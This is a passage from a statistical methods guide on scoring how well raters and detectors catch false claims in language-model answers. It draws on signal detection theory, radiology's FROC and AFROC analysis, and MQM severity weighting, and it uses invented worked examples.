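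Splitting doesn't reliably make the reference labels more accurate either. In *MiniCheck* (2024), dividing claims into two to four parts barely changed GPT-4's performance as a fact-checker and had mixed effects on smaller checkers. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made checking numerical claims worse, because some sub-questions concerned side issues. The evidence given to the checker may explain some of these differences. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.06 on a dataset where each sub-claim had its own evidence. On another dataset, where sub-claims had no evidence of their own, macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the possible labels) fell by 0.07. Too little splitting can also cause errors. In the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim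 Verification* (2026), the checker tended to accept statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

### Matching marks to claims

Researchers can avoid matching by showing raters the list of claims and asking them to mark the wrong ones. But the list prompts raters to consider every claim, which few readers do, so H will probably be higher than in ordinary reading. If the aim is to learn what people notice in a normal answer, it's better to let them highlight passages or describe errors, and match these to the claims afterwards.

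Radiologists face the same problem when they score the suspicious spots a reader marks on a scan. *Investigation of viewing procedures for interpretation of breast tomosynthesis image volumes* drew a zone around each lesion, 1.5 degrees of visual angle beyond its edge and three image slices above and below. A mark inside the zone counted as a hit, and any other mark as false. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, a reader's outline of the lesion counted if it overlapped the true one by at least half. A narrow rule can hide what the reader knew. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes a study that accepted only clicks within or on the boundary of the lesion, although many of the clicks scored as wrong suggested that the radiologist had some idea of where it was.

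Text has the same difficulty, since two people can object to the same error and highlight different words. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared models' highlights with those of human annotators. The model highlights that reviewers judged correct overlapped the human ones by 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a looser one. A rule requiring exact overlap would have counted many correct highlights as false alarms and the errors they identified as missed.

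Descriptions of errors may be easier to match than highlights. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a language model to match descriptions of errors in summaries to a reference list. Human annotators did the same matching on 140 samples. Judged against the annotators' matches, 95% of the model's matches were correct, and it found 92% of theirs.

Whoever matches marks to claims should not know which claims are false, because they could easily assign a vague comment such as "this seems off" to a nearby false claim. The rules should also specify what happens when a mark covers several claims, and whether complaints about style count. Two marks on the same claim should count once.

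### The same rater, more claims

The splitting rule and the matching rule interact. In another invented example, answers contain 100 false sentences and 900 true ones. A rater marks 40 of the false ones and 18 of the true ones, so H is 0.40 and F is 0.02. Now suppose the researcher splits every sentence into two claims, and each false sentence yields one false claim and one true one. There are still 100 false claims, but now 1,900 true ones.

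| Unit and matching rule | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 40/100 = 0.40 | 18/900 = 0.020 | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Two claims, mark covers the whole sentence | 40/100 = 0.40 | 76/1,900 = 0.040 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Two claims, mark names one claim | 40/100 = 0.40 | 18/1,900 = 0.009 | 2.09 | 1.30 |

If a mark applies to the whole sentence, each of the 40 good marks also covers a true claim, and each of the 18 mistaken marks covers two. That makes 40 + 36 = 76 false alarms, and d′ falls to 1.50. If the rater instead marks single claims, and picks the false one in each of the 40 sentences, only the 18 mistaken marks are false alarms. That is as many as when whole sentences are scored, but there are more than twice as many true claims as fully correct sentences, so d′ rises to 2.09.

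Splitting sentences further widens the gap. With four claims per sentence and still one false claim in each false sentence, d′ is 1.40 under the first matching rule and 2.35 under the second, even though the rater read the same text and objected to the same 58 sentences. A difference of 0.3 or more between two studies could therefore come entirely from how they split and matched.

Comparisons are safer if the researcher uses the same splitter and matching rule for all raters and models. Even then, the splitter may divide one model's compact sentences more finely than another model's plain ones, so it helps to publish the number of true and false claims per output and repeat the calculation with a second splitter.

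The researcher can also avoid counting true claims by reporting the average number of false marks per answer. Radiologists often report the share of lesions found together with the average number of false marks per image, since nobody can count the places on a scan where a lesion is absent. In *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, the false positive rate is the mean number of false detections per healthy person. If the 1,000 sentences in the example came from 100 answers, the rater would have 0.18 false marks per answer however finely the researcher split them. Similarly, counting distinct errors instead of false claims keeps H from being distorted when a splitter repeats a mistake. The researcher can't calculate d′ from the number of false marks per answer, but can plot the share of errors found against this number as the rater's cut-off moves. Longer answers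 offer more chances for a false mark, so outputs of very different lengths need a rate per 1,000 words or a separate comparison.

### Claims from one answer are not independent

The 2,000 claims in the invented set carry less information than 2,000 claims from separate answers would. Errors cluster within answers, partly because one false statement leads to others. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were significantly less accurate than early ones, and suggest that this is partly because earlier errors carry over. Raters' marks also cluster within answers. A rater who knows little about a drug may miss every error in an answer about it, while one who spots a blunder early may read the rest with suspicion or stop looking for errors.

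An interval that treats every claim as independent is therefore usually too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the correction for test questions that come in groups, and the same formula works for claims:

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

For the hit rate, n is the number of false claims, sᵢ is 1 if the rater marked claim i and 0 otherwise, and s̄ is H. SE is the ordinary standard error. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different false claims from the same answer. If raters tend to mark or miss these claims together, most products in the sum are positive and the clustered standard error grows. Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

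A quicker estimate uses the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates it as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average number of items per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike items in a group are. With 10 claims per answer and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 2,000 claims then give about as much information as 1,050 independent ones, and intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide as if all the claims were independent.

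Spreading a verdict over the claims makes the problem much worse, because all the true claims in an answer then share one outcome. For the F of 0.30 obtained this way, the ordinary standard error is 0.011 and the clustered one is 0.032. An interval based on the ordinary standard error would therefore make the wrong d′ look very precise.

The easiest way to estimate the uncertainty in d′ itself is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data. The researcher draws 200 answers at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all the claims and marks for each answer drawn. The researcher then recalculates H, F and d′, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the d′ values. Drawing single claims instead would understate the variance, just as a test on the single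 rows does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains this for similar data. Where only an overall rate had been kept for 670 model outputs from 52 prompts, that study calculated the interval as if there were 52 observations. A researcher who has lost the claim-level data can do the same with the number of answers.

Marks are also grouped by rater, since a lenient rater is lenient on many answers. If every rater judges every answer, the researcher can draw raters and answers separately and keep the marks of each drawn rater on each drawn answer. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes this as the pigeonhole bootstrap. No resampling method gives exactly the right variance for this design, but the pigeonhole bootstrap errs toward overestimating it and usually makes intervals only slightly too wide.

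Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring raters' habits. Using a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, they simulated a comparison of two models with 5,000 ratings. The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when the same drawn raters judged every conversation, but it fell to 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *LongEval* (2023), a guide to human evaluation of long summaries, draws annotators separately for each summary, so its intervals may be too narrow for the same reason. In another dataset, the same raters judged batches of 20 comments, and Pandita and colleagues needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to detect a difference in accuracy once they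 kept the batches together. These were ratings of safety and toxicity, so the size of the effect may differ when raters score individual claims.

The number of raters can matter more than the number of claims. Wen and colleagues had ten programmers judge their models' code. A confidence interval based on resampling only the programs would apply to those ten programmers and not to others, however many parts each program was split into. With so few raters, even a bootstrap that resamples them tends to give intervals that are too narrow.

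### Errors of omission

An answer that leaves out the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin may contain no false claim. Claim scoring would then give no credit to a rater who complains about the omission, and would count the complaint as a false alarm if the researcher matched it to the nearest sentence. Precision scores also miss omissions. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts.

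*Beyond Precision* (2026) adds a measure of recall, the share of relevant facts that a response covers. It compares the claims in the response with a reference list of facts and gives important facts more weight. A researcher who has a list of required points for labeling whole answers can also use it to test whether raters notice omissions, by labeling each point present or missing in each answer. A missing point is the signal, and a rater detects it by reporting that something is missing, so the rating form needs a place for such reports, separate from the marks on the text.

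In an invented example, 50 answers should each contain four points, and 40 of the 200 points are missing. A rater reports 24 of the missing points and wrongly reports 8 of the 160 that are present. H is 0.60 and F is 0.05, so d′ is 1.90 and c is 0.70. Researchers should keep these figures separate from those for false claims, because noticing what an answer lacks is a different skill from recognizing a false statement. A rater may also report a missing point that isn't on the list. Before counting that as a mistake, the researcher should check whether the list is incomplete, preferably without knowing who made the report.

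## From claim marks to a verdict on the whole response

The rater's d′ in the invented set of 200 is 2.15 when scored by claims, but 1.28 when scored by whole answers under the strict threshold. Part of the gap comes from errors that the rater noticed and tolerated. The rest comes from combining several marks into one verdict. A short calculation shows how this lowers d′, and that d′ and c for whole outputs depend on how long the outputs are.

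### The chance of at least one mark

Suppose a rater approves an output only if they mark none of its claims. They mark each false claim with probability h and each true claim with probability f, independently of their other marks.

The chance of leaving one false claim unmarked is 1 − h, so the chance of leaving k of them unmarked is (1 − h)^k. An output with n claims also has n − k true ones, and the chance of leaving all of those unmarked is (1 − f)^(n − k). The product of the two is the chance of approval, and the remainder is the chance of rejection:

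P(reject) = 1 − (1 − h)^k (1 − f)^(n − k)

The formula gives the false-alarm rate F for a correct output, where k = 0, and the hit rate H for an output with k ≥ 1 false claims.

An invented rater with h = 0.40 and f = 0.01 has a claim-level d′ of 2.07 and a c of 1.29. Suppose an answer has 10 claims, one of them false. The rater leaves the false claim unmarked with probability 0.60 and all nine true ones unmarked with probability 0.99^9 = 0.914, so the probability of rejecting the answer, H, is 1 − 0.60 × 0.914 = 0.45. For a sound answer of the same length, the probability of rejection, F, is 1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096. The response-level d′ is therefore 1.19 and c is 0.71. About 5 of the 45 percentage points in H are rejections for the wrong reason, in which the rater marked only true claims.

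### How length changes both estimates

The next table applies the same h and f to answers of different lengths. Every flawed answer has exactly one false claim.

| Claims per answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.37 |

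If a single marked claim is enough to reject an answer, a rater who wrongly marks one true claim in a hundred will reject about a third of fully correct answers with 40 claims. When an answer contains one false claim, the rater has a 40% chance of marking that claim whatever the answer's length, but the chance of wrongly marking a true claim grows with length. If one model writes 10 claims per answer and another writes 40, a researcher who looked only at verdicts would conclude that raters were worse at judging the second model and much more likely to reject its answers.

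A rater could hold F at 0.10 for the longer answers by demanding more evidence before marking a claim. If the claim-level d′ stayed at 2.07, f would have to drop to about 0.003, and h would fall from 0.40 to 0.24. The response-level d′ would then be 0.79, still well below 1.19.

The effect on d′ reverses if the number of errors grows with the length of the answer. Suppose one claim in ten is false in every flawed answer. Then d′ rises from 1.19 at 10 claims to 1.43 at 20 and 1.78 at 40, because the rater has more chances to find an error. Over the same lengths, c falls from 0.71 to 0.19 and then −0.45, which is faster than before. So length alone can raise or lower d′, but under the any-mark rule it moves c towards rejection in both cases.

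Real answers contain more errors as they get longer. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted answers from RAGTruth, the collection Shen used, into fifths by length. For one 13-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with invented or unsupported content rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If each claim were equally likely to be false, the longest answers would need about six times as many claims as the shortest to produce that rise.

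Raters could use this as a shortcut. Suppose a rater sees only the shortest and longest fifths of that model's answers, and approves every short one and rejects every long one without reading them. H would be 0.85/(0.27 + 0.85) = 0.76 and F would be 0.15/(0.73 + 0.15) = 0.17, so d′ would be about 1.66, better than the invented rater's 1.28 under the strict threshold. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same weakness in automatic detectors of false content, since simple length statistics often did as well as much more elaborate methods. However, its labels came from a language model acting as judge, and a judge biased against long answers would exaggerate the pattern.

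The obvious remedy is to calculate H and F separately for outputs of similar length. When the RAGTruth answers were divided into fifths by length, a flawed answer was longer than a clean one in the same fifth only 54% to 57% of the time, so length was a poor guide to which answers were flawed. H and F should be calculated this way for software detectors as well as for people. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) tests a detector that scores an answer by the span where a model was least confident, which is close to rejecting any answer that has a mark. The detector's false-alarm rate was higher for the longest answers, as the formula would predict.

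### When marks are not independent

The calculation so far treats each mark as independent, but raters don't work that way. In the invented set of 200, the rater marked 76 of the 180 false claims (42%) in the 60 answers with a major error. If the marks were independent, the rater would have caught at least one of an answer's three false claims in about 48 answers. The rater did so in only 38, marking two claims in each of those and none in the other 22. A researcher can run this check on real data by comparing the number of flawed outputs in which the rater found nothing with the number expected from (1 − h)^k.

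Uneven knowledge produces this kind of clustering. Suppose a rater recognizes 80% of false claims on subjects they know and none on other subjects, and half of the answers are on subjects they know. Overall, h is still 0.40. If each flawed answer has one false claim, the response-level results don't change. But if three of the 10 claims are false, H is 0.53 instead of 0.80 and d′ is 1.38 instead of 2.14, because the rater finds all three errors in some answers when one would have been enough to reject them.

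Raters who stop at the first error they mark cause the opposite problem. The response-level H and F are still correct, because under the any-mark rule the verdict is the same whether or not the rater reads on, but the claim-level h is too low. Suppose a response has three false claims, and a rater who read to the end would mark each with probability 0.40 and make no stray marks. A rater who stops early marks one false claim with probability 0.784 and otherwise none, which averages 0.784/3 = 0.26 of the false claims. Putting 0.26 into the formula gives a predicted hit rate of 0.60 instead of 0.78. The instructions should therefore ask raters to read to the end, or the researcher should score only the text up to the first mark.

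A halo effect, in which one impression colours the rest of the reading, can make a rater too suspicious or too trusting. A rater who has spotted a blunder may mark true claims nearby as well. These extra marks don't change the verdict, because the rater has already rejected the answer, but they raise f if the researcher pools all true claims, and the formula would then predict too many rejections of sound answers. Estimating f from sound outputs alone avoids this. A confident, well-organized opening may instead lead the rater to trust everything after it, which lowers h for late errors.

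Tiredness changes h and f themselves, so figures from short outputs may not apply to long ones. If h dropped to 0.20 and f to 0.005 over 40 claims, d′ would be 0.50 instead of 0.68, and c would be 0.66 instead of 0.10. The tired rater would look lenient, whereas from the table above, one would expect a rater of long answers to look fairly neutral.

Evidence on whether late claims differ from early ones is mixed. Min and colleagues found that later facts in biographies were less accurate, and other researchers have seen error rates rise as mistakes accumulate. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) reports no systematic rise in errors towards the end of the outputs it studied, and its automatic detectors did no worse on later claims. However, the subset with the longest outputs was too small for significance tests, and because software doesn't tire,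 the detector results are a poor guide to how human raters judge late claims.

### Rejecting only at two marks

A rater, or a researcher who converts marks into verdicts, could reject a response only if it has at least two marks. The chance of rejection is then 1 minus the chance of no marks minus the chance of exactly one. The table compares the two rules for the same invented rater, with h = 0.40, f = 0.01 and independent marks.

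| Flawed answers | Reject at | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 claims false | One mark | 0.45 | 0.096 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 1 of 10 claims false | Two marks | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.84 | 2.21 |
| 3 of 10 claims false | One mark | 0.80 | 0.096 | 2.14 | 0.24 |
| 3 of 10 claims false | Two marks | 0.38 | 0.004 | 2.33 | 1.47 |
| 1 of 40 claims false | One mark | 0.59 | 0.331 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
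| 1 of 40 claims false | Two marks | 0.16 | 0.061 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 3 of 40 claims false | One mark | 0.85 | 0.331 | 1.48 | −0.30 |
| 3 of 40 claims false | Two marks | 0.50 | 0.061 | 1.54 | 0.78 |

At 40 claims, the two-mark rule cuts false alarms from 33% of sound answers to 6%. But it can reject an answer with a single false claim only if the rater also marks a true one, which is why H is 0.04 in the second row. With three false claims, the rule gives a slightly higher d′ than rejecting on any mark, but it misses more than half of the bad answers at 10 claims.

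Which rule is better depends on how many false claims the researcher accepts in a response. If the researcher accepts one, as in the legal example, the rater has to tell answers with three false claims from answers with one. For answers with 10 claims, rejecting on any mark gives a d′ of 0.96, and rejecting on two or more marks gives 1.49. A mismatch between the rater's rule and the researcher's threshold therefore looks like poor discrimination.

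### Free-response analysis in radiology

Radiologists also deal with many possible findings in one item. *A brief history of FROC paradigm data analysis* (Chakraborty, 2013) describes their method, free-response receiver operating characteristic (FROC) analysis. A reader marks every region of an image that seems suspicious enough to report, rates each one, and earns credit only for marks close enough to a real lesion. An ordinary receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve uses only one rating for each image and plots H against F as the cut-off moves.

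*The FROC paradigm and visual search*, a chapter of Chakraborty's online book, traces the term "free-response" to a 1961 experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a tone in noise, without knowing how many tones there would be or when. Listeners could press as many times as they liked, and each press either matched a tone or didn't. In 1969 Miller plotted the results of such tasks as a curve, and by the late 1970s Bunch and colleagues had applied it to radiology.

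The FROC curve plots the share of all lesions that the reader marked, which corresponds to h, against the average number of marks per image that are not on any lesion. Counting only the marks with the highest rating gives the first point on the curve, and adding lower ratings one at a time gives the others.

*Empirical plots from FROC data*, another chapter by Chakraborty, calls it naive to estimate how many false marks were possible by dividing the area of the image by the area of a lesion. Lesions differ in size, some regions are more likely than others to contain one, and readers don't attend equally to every region. A researcher can see which lesions a reader failed to mark, but not which normal spots the reader considered and did not mark.

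Whether a mark counts as a hit depends on the matching criterion. For a round lesion 10 mm across, Chakraborty suggests a "touching coins" rule that accepts any mark within 10 mm of the lesion's centre. Park (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems*, explains that LUNA16, a public competition for software that finds nodules in lung scans, required a mark to be closer to the centre than the nodule's radius, which would be 5 mm for this lesion. A mark 7 mm from the centre is therefore a hit under the first rule and a false mark under the second. Haygood, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *On the choice of acceptance radius in free-response observer performance studies*, compared radii on the readings of 21 radiologists. They call the choice subjective and found little guidance in the literature. Chakraborty recommends against any rigid definition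 and would ask an independent radiologist to settle doubtful marks. If several marks fall on one lesion, only the one with the highest rating counts, and the others are not treated as false marks.

Chakraborty's model of how readers search an image leads to a close relative of the rejection formula. Let λ be the average number of normal spots on an image that look suspicious, ν the chance that a lesion looks suspicious, and L the number of lesions. A reader who marks everything suspicious makes at least one mark with probability

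1 − e^(−λ) (1 − ν)^L

The term for lesions is the same as the term for false claims. The other term uses an average number of false marks, λ, in place of a count of true claims. For 40 true claims and f = 0.01, λ is 0.4, and e^(−0.4) is 0.670, against 0.669 for 0.99^40. *ROC predictions of the RSM*, a third chapter of the book, lists the independence assumptions behind the formula and works through the effect of λ. In one example, λ rises from 0.5 to 5 while the lesions stay the same. The share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal rises from 22% to 92%, and the share of diseased images called abnormal rises from 72% to 97%. By the usual formula, d′ falls from 1.35 to 0.50, so images that draw more false marks lower d′ much as longer answers do.

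The search model also puts a ceiling on the share of normal images a rater can reject. The two-curve picture has no such ceiling, because a rater who moves the cut-off far enough to the left rejects everything. In the search model, a rater can't mark a spot that never looked suspicious, so even one who marks every suspicious spot approves a share e^(−λ) of normal images. With λ at 0.5, a rater can reject at most 39% of them.

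Radiologists have doubts about independence too. In *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025) acknowledge that critics find the assumption hard to justify. Their method still worked well in simulations with mild dependence, and they defend the assumption for software that scores each suspicious spot separately, because its result for one spot is unlikely to affect its result for another. That reasoning doesn't apply to people who read a whole answer or to language models that judge it in one pass.

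### The highest-rated mark and the AFROC curve

Radiologists usually take the rating of an image's highest-rated mark as the verdict on the whole image. This is the any-mark rule with an adjustable cut-off, and it also credits readers for diseased images in which they marked only normal tissue.

The average number of false marks doesn't determine how many scans the reader would reject. Park compares two sets of 100 scans that both average one false mark per scan. In the first set, one scan has all 100 false marks, and in the second, every scan has one. If all the scans were normal, the any-mark rule would reject 1% of the first set and 100% of the second. If the false marks were scattered at random, as the search model assumes, the rule would reject 63%.

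The horizontal axis of the FROC curve also has no upper limit, which makes the area under the curve a bad summary. A reader who found every lesion and made no false marks would have a vertical line for a curve, and so an area of zero. Chakraborty compared the areas for 20 combinations of reader and imaging method. Combinations with a larger area under the ordinary ROC curve tended, if anything, to have a smaller area under the FROC curve.

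The alternative FROC curve, or AFROC, fixes this. It keeps the share of lesions found on the vertical axis, but its horizontal axis is the share of normal images whose highest-rated mark reaches the cut-off. Both axes run from 0 to 1. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen lesion has a higher rating than any mark on a randomly chosen normal image, with ties counting half. (A weighted version lets some lesions count for more.)

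An invented example in text shows the calculation. Four sound answers have highest-rated marks of none, none, none and 2 on a scale of 1 to 3. Five errors in other answers have ratings of 3, 2, 1, none and none. That makes 20 pairs of an error and a sound answer:

| Error's rating | Wins | Ties | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
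| None | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The total is 13.5, so the area is 13.5/20 = 0.675. Guessing scores 0.5 on an ordinary ROC curve. On the AFROC curve, a reader who marks nothing also scores 0.5, because they put no marks on the normal images, and a reader who marks only normal tissue scores close to 0.

The area under the AFROC curve still depends on the length of the answer. For the invented rater with h = 0.40 and f = 0.01, and marks without ratings, the area falls from 0.65 for answers with 10 claims to 0.53 for answers with 40. Radiologists seldom have to think about this because images from one kind of scan are all roughly the same size, but one chatbot answer may be ten times as long as another.

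### Marks on text

Most of the method transfers easily. Raters can highlight passages and rate their confidence in each mark. The researcher can then draw either curve from these marks without splitting the true text into claims.

The AFROC curve needs error-free outputs, though, and few long texts may qualify. Among the longest fifth of the RAGTruth answers described above, only 15% had no marked errors. For an analysis with very few normal cases, *Extracolonic findings*, a study of low-dose colon scans, used a variant that also includes the highest-rated false mark on each diseased image. Applied to text, this variant could use many more answers, but it would bring back the halo effect, since a rater who has found one real error may more readily mark true claims as errors.

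People also disagree about which long texts are sound. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), annotators of near-perfect translations several paragraphs long often differed on whether a subtle flaw was a minor error at all, so their "error-free" labels were inconsistent. If one annotator labels a translation error-free and another doesn't, a rater who marks the flaw has raised a false alarm under the first label but scored a hit under the second.

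The lesion is the hardest thing to carry over to text, because it has a centre and a diameter, while a textual error has no agreed edges. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same summaries. On the longer summaries, their agreement on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.34 when any overlap counted as a match, and 0.20 when the overlapping marks also had to have the same error type.

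Annotators differ in how many errors they mark as well as where they mark them. *LLMs as Span Annotators* compared people's marks on translations from English with the average for several models. The models left 29% of the Japanese translations unmarked and people left 88%, so under the any-mark rule the models would reject 71% and people 12%. Matching rules can't remove that difference. On the Icelandic translations, people made more marks than the models, 2.5 per translation against 1.9, but the two groups would reject similar shares, 82% and 86%.

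Some errors involve more than one passage. If an answer gives the daily limit as 1,200 mg in one paragraph and 2,400 mg in another, a rater may mark either figure, and a researcher who has listed only the wrong one as an error would count a mark on the other as false. The researcher can avoid this by listing, before any rater sees the text, every passage where a mark would show that the rater noticed the error. For statements that are false only because of an earlier mistake, like steps 2 and 3 of the tank argument, the list should also state whether they are separate errors or further places to mark the same one. Raters have to report omissions separately, because there is no passage to mark.

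## Weighting errors by severity

The AFROC curve counts a wrong launch year and a denied drug interaction as one error each. A response-level threshold can treat them differently, but only by sorting each answer into one of two categories. Severity weights instead count minor errors a little and major ones a lot. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice changes d′ and c even when the rater's verdicts stay the same.

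### Grades and the numbers attached to them

The best-known scheme comes from translation. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) dates from 2014, and since 2021 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition, has used it to judge systems. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, describe the current version. An annotator marks each error, names its type (such as a mistranslation or an omission) and gives it one of four grades:

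| Grade | Effect on the text | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or not the translator's fault | 0 |
| Minor | Limited effect on how usable, clear or reliable it is | 1 |
| Major | Serious effect on understanding, reliability or use | 5 |
| Critical | Unfit for its purpose, or a risk of serious harm | 25 |

The grade depends on an error's consequences, so the same kind of mistake can receive any grade. In the scheme of Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, a punctuation error can be critical in a sensitive passage and harmless elsewhere. MQM users may change the severity weights and also weight types of error, for instance by counting accuracy more than style in a contract. Transius penalizes a repeated wrong term only once per text, while W3C's *MQM Terminology* lets users give repeated errors a reduced count.

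Most machine translation research uses a simpler set of weights from Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They dropped the critical grade because they expected annotators to disagree about where it began. They fixed the minor weight at 1, tried major weights from 1 to 10, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking translation systems stably and telling them apart. They chose it on these statistical grounds and did not find that a major error does five times the harm of a minor one.

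These weights are still in use. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* keeps 5 and 1, with 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) also uses 5 and 1, having found no meaningful difference between critical and major errors in fluent translations. *LQM* (2026) and *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) keep the critical grade at 25. Many recent WMT evaluations use a shorter procedure called error span annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark minor and major errors and then choose an overall score from 0 to 100, so no weights are needed.

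A severity scheme can rank errors without weighting them. Many hospitals classify medication errors with an index from a US body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. It has nine ordered categories, from A, for circumstances that could lead to an error, to I, for an error that may have contributed to a patient's death, but it doesn't set how many errors in one category equal one in another. The categories also depend largely on what happened to the patient. A wrong dose falls into category B if a nurse catches it before the patient receives it, and into category I if it may have contributed to the patient's death. People grading a chatbot's answer usually can't know what the reader did next, so they have to grade the harm an error could cause.

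### A weighted hit rate

To weight the hit rate, the researcher adds up the weights of the flawed outputs that the rater rejected and divides by the weights of all the flawed outputs. In the invented set of 200 answers, the rater rejected 18 of the 60 answers with only minor errors and 42 of the 60 with a major error. If the first group has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 5,

H = (1 × 18 + 5 × 42) / (1 × 60 + 5 × 60) = 228/360 = 0.63

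Sound answers have no errors to weight, so F is still 0.10. With z(0.633) = 0.341, d′ is 1.62 and c is 0.47. The next table gives d′ and c for other weights on the major errors.

| Weight of a major error | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 0.43 |
| 25 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.40 |

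A weight of 1 gives the same figures as the strict threshold. As the weight grows, the figures approach 1.81 and 0.38, the result of leaving out the answers with minor errors. A weight of 5 already moves the results about two thirds of the way from the first pair of figures to the second, so the choice between 5 and 25 matters less here than the choice between 1 and 5.

The choice of weight affects d′ more when a rater's rejection rates for minor and major errors are further apart. If the rater rejects both equally often, every weight gives the same H.

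Quite different raters can also have the same weighted rate of 0.63. Someone who rejected 80% of the answers with minor errors and 60% of those with a major error would score (0.8 + 5 × 0.6)/6, or 0.63. This second rater approves 24 dangerous answers and the original rater approves 18, but their rates match because the second rater rejects more of the answers with minor errors.

The weighted rate is the hit rate one would expect if major errors were five times as common, as in a set with 60 minor-error answers and 300 major-error ones. It therefore doesn't remove the problem of comparing two models whose errors differ in severity. In the earlier comparison of an older and a newer model, whose raters behaved identically, weighting minor errors by 1 and major errors by 5 gives d′ values of 1.74 and 1.41. The false difference is 0.33, down from 0.51 under the strict threshold.

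Weights also make the sample less informative, because the result depends heavily on a few items. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of items is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 360²/1,560, or about 83 instead of 120. The 95% interval for the weighted d′ runs from about 1.2 to 2.1, which covers nearly the whole range in the table.

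### Adding up penalties

Researchers often use the same weights to set the reference label instead. They add up the weights of all the errors in an output and call the output incorrect if this penalty total passes a limit. Every incorrect output then counts once, whatever its errors, whereas in a weighted hit rate the weights determine how much each verdict counts.

In one of the MQM settings that Lommel and colleagues describe, a text passes with up to 10 penalty points per 1,000 words. A 1,000-word text with ten minor errors and one with two major errors therefore both pass, but raters may judge them differently. Suppose a rater notices 30% of minor errors and 70% of major ones, independently of each other. The rater will notice at least one error in 97% of the texts with ten minor errors and in 91% of those with two major ones. If the rater rejects a text for any noticed error, the two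 kinds of text are rejected about equally often. If the rater tolerates minor errors, texts with ten minor errors are never rejected for their errors, while those with two major errors are still rejected 91% of the time.

Penalty totals can also hide the most serious errors. A 2,500-word text with one critical error has 25 points, or exactly 10 per 1,000 words, so it would pass. Many systems therefore fail any text that has a critical error. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts graded translations of the ancient physician Galen. The translations of one text averaged 79.9 out of 100 but contained 57 critical errors in 30 passages. The study reports critical errors in a separate column, without which a reader might take 79.9 for a fairly safe result.

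Totals grow with length, so most schemes divide by the number of words. *LQM* uses

score = 100 × (1 − total penalty / number of words)

with a minimum of 0. One major error costs a 20-word sentence 25 points and a 200-word passage 2.5. Dividing in this way assumes that people tolerate twice as many errors in a text twice as long. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who found that this made scores too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. The buyer would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but would fail a seven-page sample at three or four, not seven. When Lommel and colleagues surveyed quality specialists, the number of errors they would accept rose roughly with the logarithm of the length.

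Averaging severity across claims can hide a serious error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to give each claim in an answer a severity from 0 to 1, then takes the mean. An answer with one claim at severity 1 and nine true claims scores 0.1, the same as an answer with ten claims at severity 0.1.

### Lesion weights in radiology

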